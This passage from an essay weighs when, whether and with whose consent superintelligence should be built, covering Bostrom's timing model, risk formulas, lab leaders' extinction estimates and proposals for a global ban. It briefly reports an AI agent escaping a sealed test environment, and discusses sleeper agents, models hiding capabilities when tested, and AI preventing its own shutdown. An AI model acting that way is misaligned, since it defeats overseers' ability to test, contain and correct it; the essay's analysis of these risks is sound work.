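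His argument is stronger when he asks whether a delay would change the long run at all. A pause that only postponed the same gamble, at the same odds, would have no benefit on the longtermist view and would lead to more deaths on the person-affecting view.

### What living people want

A person can reject Bostrom's figures without being a longtermist. Readers who discussed *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online pointed out that living people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to grow up, and many want humanity to continue. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting stance as correct, only as part of a more plausible view, and that this part is worth working out separately. He added that concern for children makes the best date for superintelligence later, while concern for parents makes it earlier. He said the wish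 for the world not to end belongs in another analysis, which he has not yet done.

Leaving out future generations is a serious omission, because even a little concern for them can greatly lengthen the optimal wait before launching AI. One reader reran the simple timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait grew from eight months to 11 years. These people could still expect to live another 1,008 years, down from 1,120, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

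How much people care about future generations is open to dispute. Häggström, who also wants a majority of the world to consent first, expects most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. On the other side, one commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked directly about human extinction did not find it uniquely bad. Still, the reader's calculation requires only modest concern, much weaker than a longtermist's.

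Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom writes that p could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. In his simple model, as in Jones's models, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should prefer it to the first, because about 240 million people would survive to continue the species.

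Bostrom answered that the model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology progress. He added that some people object to very unequal outcomes, even when everyone had the same chance. The distinction between killing and allowing deaths has some force for bystanders, but less for a company that knowingly launches the system. The appeal to equality is weaker still, because it gives us a reason to prefer that nobody survives rather than only some people.

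Bostrom's model also leaves out fates worse than death. Several readers worried about a future in which a few people control the AI and everyone else lives in servitude. Medicine that could keep people healthy for 1,400 years could also prolong their suffering for that long. If a life like that is as bad as a good one is good, each percentage point of risk of servitude lowers the break-even risk of extinction by two points. A 10% chance of servitude would lower the break-even risk from 97% to 77%, and it would be much lower still for someone who thinks extreme suffering outweighs any pleasure.

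Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify a longer wait, even before they arrived, if people could foresee them. In his scenario where the capability is five years away and today's risk is 50%, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate fell to one in 1,400 before launch. In the simple timing model, with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, even halving the death rate would lengthen the wait from eight months to six and a half years.

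One critic complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely life-extending treatments are. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If so, people alive now may not need to risk building superintelligence to live longer, or at least not yet.

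## Comparing the bet with waiting, refusing or letting others build

People who refuse to build superintelligence still face the background risk, and AI might reduce it. Anyone who cares mainly about survival should therefore compare the total risk on each path, including the risk from AI.

### Total risk

Let b₀ be the chance that something other than AI causes an existential catastrophe this century if nobody builds superintelligence. Let b₁ be the same chance if somebody builds it and it goes well. The chance of getting through the century is 1 − b₀ without superintelligence and (1 − p)(1 − b₁) with it, so building lowers the total risk when

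p < (b₀ − b₁)/(1 − b₁)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that b₀ is 10% and superintelligence would cut it to 2%. Building then makes humanity safer if p is below about 8%. The total risk from building is 6.9% if p is 5% and 21.6% if p is 20%, compared with 10% from refusing.

Waiting can carry less risk than either building AI now or never building it. If ten years of safety research lowered p from 5% to 3%, the total risk would be about 5.7%, including about one percentage point from ten more years of the old dangers. AI's help against other catastrophes is therefore a better reason to build it eventually than to build it now. If AI makes those catastrophes more likely, this reason disappears, because b₁ would be larger than b₀ and building AI would raise the total risk however low p was.

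### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

Tyler Cowen, the economist who put the doubling game to Bankman-Fried, denies that keeping the present world is an option. *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023) argued that most living Americans had spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", with their country dominant and no truly radical change in technology. Cowen thought AI was about to bring such a change, while war in Ukraine and tension over Taiwan were straining American dominance. If upheaval is coming anyway, he reasoned, we should at least gain something from it. AI could bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks and prolong American leadership, whereas waiting might let China build it first. He saw no prospect of an international agreement.

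Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism" about extinction. Nobody foresaw the printing press's effects when it was new, and he thinks every specific story about AI's distant effects is unlikely, including the one in which everyone dies. He suspects that people who argue about extinction for long talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated society that holds together. He supported research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and had funded some of it.

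In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses the name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill us, but that wouldn't make the danger 1%. History doesn't supply a usable base rate either. A hundred major inventions have not wiped out humanity, but Alexander also points to about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced the one before it.

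Alexander goes too far when he says that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. He gets that number by dividing the future into "extinction" and "everything else", and someone who divided it into three would get 33%. This is the same mistake as counting alien scenarios. But he is right that ignorance is no reason to move p towards zero. Ignorance also counts against Cowen's belief that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, since that is a long-range forecast too.

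Cowen's point about the bubble still holds. It lowers V0, the value of declining the bet, because declining leads to a rougher world than we are used to. For someone who thought success would be 1.5 times as good as declining, cutting V0 by a fifth would raise the break-even risk from 33% to 47%. This doesn't mean we should build as fast as possible.

In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner compared the AI debate to the one over Covid-19. Some people wanted lockdowns forever and others wanted to let the virus spread, but he thought the most useful thing anyone did was speed up vaccines. For AI, he proposed a crash programme of alignment research, with independent auditors testing powerful models before release. His growth model with Trammell also treats a halt as risky. He agreed with Cowen that the United States must stay ahead of China. But he thought of advanced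 AI as a weapon more powerful than nuclear bombs, and false alarms have nearly set off nuclear war more than once. He put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over 20 years.

Aschenbrenner also noted that Cowen had earlier dismissed forecasts of rapid AI progress as impossible, and that many of the people who got those forecasts right were worried about control. Their record deserves some weight, but predicting that models will improve is a different skill from predicting what a superintelligence would do to us, which nobody has a record of doing.

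### What the builders say about the odds

Several heads of AI companies have conceded risks far above Aaronson's 2%, or declined to give a number. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports the answer Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave when asked for his "p(doom)", the industry's term for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked a similar question a year later.

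| Leader | Figure | What it refers to | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | AI's future going "really, really badly" | September 2025 |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | up to 20% | p(doom), as Axios relayed it | by September 2025 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | none | asked about a 10% chance of extinction, he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate | September 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | none | signed an open letter on extinction risk from AI | May 2023 |

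It is unclear whether Amodei's 25% is a probability of extinction. He gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well", which leaves no room for a mediocre future, so the figure seems more like a rough measure of worry than a forecast. If it does mean extinction, the bet is justified only if success would be at least a third better than declining the bet. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that numbers like these sound scientific but aren't based on data.

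That complaint is fair, and Altman avoids it by refusing to give a number. But he also called the risk of extinction unacceptable, and someone who can't estimate a risk can't know that it is acceptably low. Other dangerous industries deal with this through safety cases, structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes them as a goal and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

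### Why they build it

Most of the leaders' explanations put the benefits first. Amodei has written about fitting a century of scientific progress into a decade. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They say AI is already helping to find treatments for diseases and defend against cyberattacks.

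The leaders also say the technology is coming whatever they do. Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes ways AI could go wrong, from systems with bad goals to people who use it to seize power. But he also writes that humanity is entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

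The next step in the argument is that if somebody is bound to build the technology, it should be somebody careful. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said he and his colleagues had concluded that a technology this important had to be built well, and that AI models are hard to control because developers grow them more than build them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's precautions. Researchers keep new models in sealed test environments with no live internet access, test and monitor them before staff use them widely, and add protections against misuse before public release. OpenAI had reason to tighten these precautions. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from such an environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI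 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The episode is good evidence both that a leading company will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage for safety and that careful companies make mistakes.

### Would others build it anyway?

Suppose a careful lab could build superintelligence with a 10% risk of extinction, while a reckless rival would run a 20% risk. If the rival is certain to build it and the careful lab can forestall this by finishing first, the careful lab halves the danger. More generally, if q is the chance that the rival would build it, going first lowers the risk only when

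careful lab's risk < q × rival's risk

With these numbers, building lowers the risk only if q is above 50% and the careful lab also keeps the rival from building later. If both systems get built and the risks are independent, the total risk is 28%, which is higher than if only the rival builds.

Even when building is the right choice for the careful lab, it may be the wrong one for humanity. If both labs stopped, neither would add any risk, so humanity is choosing between a 10% risk in pursuit of the prize and no risk from the labs but the dangers of a world without superintelligence. The rival's recklessness doesn't justify humanity taking that bet. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, likens "if we don't, someone else will" to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off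 than if they had cooperated.

Labs also affect q by entering the race. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that distrust of DeepMind helped lead to OpenAI, and that distrust of OpenAI then led to both Anthropic and xAI. Each group may have been right to think itself more careful than the last, but the result was four projects instead of one.

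The leaders' recent statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can stop. Amodei said "We need to slow down" in a September 2026 CBS News interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Altman and Brockman wrote in November that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading lab should be willing to commit to the same. They want the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Proposing such an agreement makes sense only if competitors can be restrained. But Constantin points out that the proposal lacks a first limit, a way to decide who checks compliance, and consequences for labs that break the rules. Until someone settles these details, each company has the same reason to race as before.

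In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, using the leaders' warnings against them. The suit seeks to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that it relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. The warnings are better evidence that the companies knew of a danger than of how large it is.

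### A ban, and perhaps superintelligence much later

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think careful labs would kill everyone too. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that p is close to 1 for any superintelligence made with methods like today's.

Their argument starts with training. Developers adjust billions of numbers in an AI system until its behaviour looks right, so nobody chooses the resulting goals or can read them from the numbers. Goals that produce good behaviour in training may produce different behaviour once the system has more options. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and they invented sweeteners with no calories. Whatever its goals, the system can probably achieve more of them by taking resources that people need and preventing them from switching it off, which would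 leave developers no second attempt.

If they are right, a bigger prize doesn't rescue the bet, because waiting offers the same prize at better odds. Let s be the share of the prize that remains after the wait, allowing for people who die in the meantime, background risk and the chance that a temporary ban becomes permanent. Waiting is better when

s × (1 − p later) > 1 − p now

The value of success appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels. A ban that lowered p from 95% to 50% would be worthwhile even if it lost almost 90% of that value. A ban that lowered p from 10% to 5% would be worthwhile only if it lost less than about 5%. The case for a long ban therefore depends heavily on how close p is to 1.

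In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei disputes that step, writing that people who don't work with AI every day underestimate how often clean-sounding stories about it turn out to be wrong. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström replies that if Amodei's years in the lab have shown him why these predictions would fail in humanity's favour, he should explain why. Both have a point, since a chain of plausible steps about a machine nobody has seen is a weak basis for an estimate of 95%, and the messiness of real AI doesn't give much support to an estimate of 2% either.

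Another objection is that today's models mostly do as people ask. Yudkowsky and Soares give this little weight because they share Alexander's worry about sleeper agents. Häggström adds that no set of tests covers every situation, and that a model able to recognize a test can hide its capabilities. These replies are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to check, since they treat good behaviour at any stage short of superintelligence as weak evidence against it.

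MIRI and some of its critics disagree less than one would think from their risk estimates. Paul Christiano, whose earlier estimate was 10–20%, joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect alignment to improve in time or many people to survive a loss of control, but anyone who accepts Christiano's statement and still puts the overall risk at 10–20% must expect at least one of these.

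One proposal is for governments to agree now on a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would put large collections of AI chips under international monitoring, with a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, and outlaw research into more efficient AI methods. Governments would have to be ready to destroy an illegal data centre by force. Superintelligence might come much later, perhaps after people had found ways to make themselves smarter.

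Aschenbrenner argues that a halt to AI would be unstable, because arms control is stable only if cheating is hard, and better chips and algorithms make powerful models easier to build every year. He compares a halt to eliminating nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a secret build-up by the other side would not have been decisive. If neither side were supposed to have any warheads, even a small secret stock would be decisive. A reader of Astral Codex Ten likewise would not trust another country to keep a deal that it could break in secret.

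Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training the most advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which very few factories can make and which use enough electricity to be hard to hide. This is a strong answer for the first years of a ban, but it weakens as algorithms improve. For that reason they also want to outlaw the research, which is much harder to monitor than a data centre.

Whether a ban holds depends as much on the parties' motives as on their chips. A government that believed p was close to 1 would see nothing to gain from cheating, since its own people would die too, and Häggström doubts that China's leaders are any keener to destroy the world than America's. A government that believed p was 5% might think the potential gains justified cheating. A ban would therefore be most stable if the major powers agreed that the danger was high, and Cowen's agnosticism falls far short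 of that. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a failed ban would add little danger, because a reckless builder would be hardly more dangerous than a careful one. At Aschenbrenner's 5%, handing the lead to a reckless builder could be a serious loss.

### Whose permission?

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks a family in the back seat whether to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse. AI companies are taking a risk with eight billion people and, unlike the driver, have asked almost none of them. Musk said in July 2025 that he had somewhat reconciled himself to AI turning out badly, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. He can accept that risk for himself, but other people have not agreed to it.

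The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a precedent. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and judged it very unlikely. Their written report, which came out in 1946, after the test, still called for more work on the question. They did not consult the public either, but they were keeping a wartime secret, while AI companies advertise what they are building.

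The medical rule of informed consent can't simply be extended to the whole world, because giving every person a veto would let one objector stop almost any large project. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!* he sets the minimum at consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

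A majority vote would be much fairer than a decision by a few executives, but it isn't consent in the medical sense, because people who voted no would still face the risk. Young children and future generations would have no vote. Refusing also affects people who never agreed to it, such as patients whose diseases AI might have cured, though that objection is weaker if the vote is about waiting a few years. Voters would also need a rough estimate of p to be well informed.

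Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries want to slow the race towards superintelligence. Those polls are about regulation and whether to build such systems at all, so they don't measure the highest extinction risk people would accept for a stated gain. Someone who wants a slowdown now might later accept a 1% risk, or none. The results therefore support waiting, but they don't establish how safe superintelligence would have to be before the waiting could end.
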